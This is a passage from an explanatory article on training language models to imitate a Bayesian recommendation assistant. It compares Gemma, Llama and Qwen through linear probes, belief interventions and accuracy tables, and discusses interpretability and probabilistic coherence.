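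The researchers used linear probes to estimate each model's probabilities for the user's four preferences. A linear probe is a simple formula, fitted on many examples, that reads a quantity from the numbers inside a network. The divergence from the assistant's probabilities before the final round was 0.25 for the model trained on the assistant's answers and 0.40 for the one trained on correct answers, where 0 is a perfect match. Uniform probabilities would give a divergence of 0.62 to 0.77, depending on the feature.

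A network can contain information that it doesn't use, so the researchers also changed the beliefs that the probes had found. They overwrote part of the network's internal state with a pattern typical of, for example, a user who strongly prefers long flights, and checked whether the recommendation changed when the assistant's would have changed and stayed the same otherwise. Never changing a recommendation would score 50%. The model trained on the assistant's answers scored 77%, and the one trained on correct answers scored 52%, so the second model hardly seemed to use these beliefs.

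The title comes from a final check that turns the trained model back into a hybrid. The researchers extracted the model's beliefs with probes and used the Bayesian assistant's formula to choose a flight from them. If the exact formula does much better than the model, the model is not making full use of those beliefs.

| Model | Training | Agreement with the assistant, model's own choice | Agreement, exact formula on the model's beliefs |
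|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Bayesian assistant | 84% | 86% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Correct answers | 69% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Bayesian assistant | 83% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Correct answers | 72% | 82% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Bayesian assistant | 73% | 80% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Correct answers | 68% | 74% |

After Bayesian training, calculating recommendations exactly from the model's own beliefs adds only 2 or 3 points for Gemma and Llama. These models therefore choose about as well as anyone could from their imperfect beliefs, and their remaining gap to the assistant comes mostly from those beliefs. This is not true of Qwen, which gains 7 points from exact calculation and whose recommendations hardly changed when its beliefs were changed.

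The conclusion that Gemma's choices are as good as its beliefs allow also depends on the probes. Tsvilodub and colleagues point out that a linear probe finds only information that a simple formula can extract. If a better method found more accurate beliefs inside Gemma, the conclusion would no longer hold. All of this evidence comes from one highly structured task.

### Cheaper answers, with less to check

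A trained model answers in one pass, whereas Domke's system writes many programs for each problem and FactReasoner separately compares each pair of claim and passage. Training also works in domains such as web shopping, where nobody can write the probabilistic model.

In exchange, the developer gives up a model that people can read and correct. Someone reading the energy-drink program can see that it wrongly lets the drink affect earlier matches, and can fix that line. In a trained network, the same mistake would be spread through the weights, and removing it would require new data and more training. The teacher's assumptions also end up in the weights. When Qiu and colleagues gave the Bayesian assistant a prior opposite to Gemma's initial assumptions about users, the trained Gemma scored 66% instead of 76%, and no one could have told why from its answers.

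Probes recover some of this information, but only researchers with access to the network's internals can use them. Tsvilodub and colleagues blocked different paths through Gemma's network, and their results suggest that it gathers evidence from the whole conversation at once instead of keeping a running posterior. There may therefore be no single place in the network that stores its current belief.

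It is simpler to have the language model state its beliefs and to calculate the recommendation outside it. Qiu and colleagues asked the models to rate each of the user's preferences from 1 to 5 and used those ratings in the calculation. This raised untrained Gemma's accuracy from 37% to 48%. Among the models trained on the assistant's answers, accuracy fell slightly for Gemma (from 76% to 72%) and Llama (from 75% to 72%), but the user could now read and correct the ratings. Qwen's accuracy fell from 68% to 36%, because it had learned to recommend flights without learning to report the preferences behind its recommendations.

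Training also doesn't guarantee coherent answers. The loss for soft labels scores each answer separately, so a model could give one team a 60% chance of winning without giving its opponents 40% when the question names the teams in the other order. The two answers would agree automatically if they came from a single program. Neither Bayesian teaching nor Program-based Posterior Training was tested for this kind of consistency, so it is unknown how often the trained models violate it.

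Training can improve coherence, however. Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, studied small T5 models trained on artificial texts, whose beliefs were inconsistent overall. After further training on texts the models had generated themselves, their degrees of belief gradually came to follow the laws of probability and logic. Because the models were small and the setting was artificial, a developer who relied on such training would still have to measure coherence on each new kind of question.
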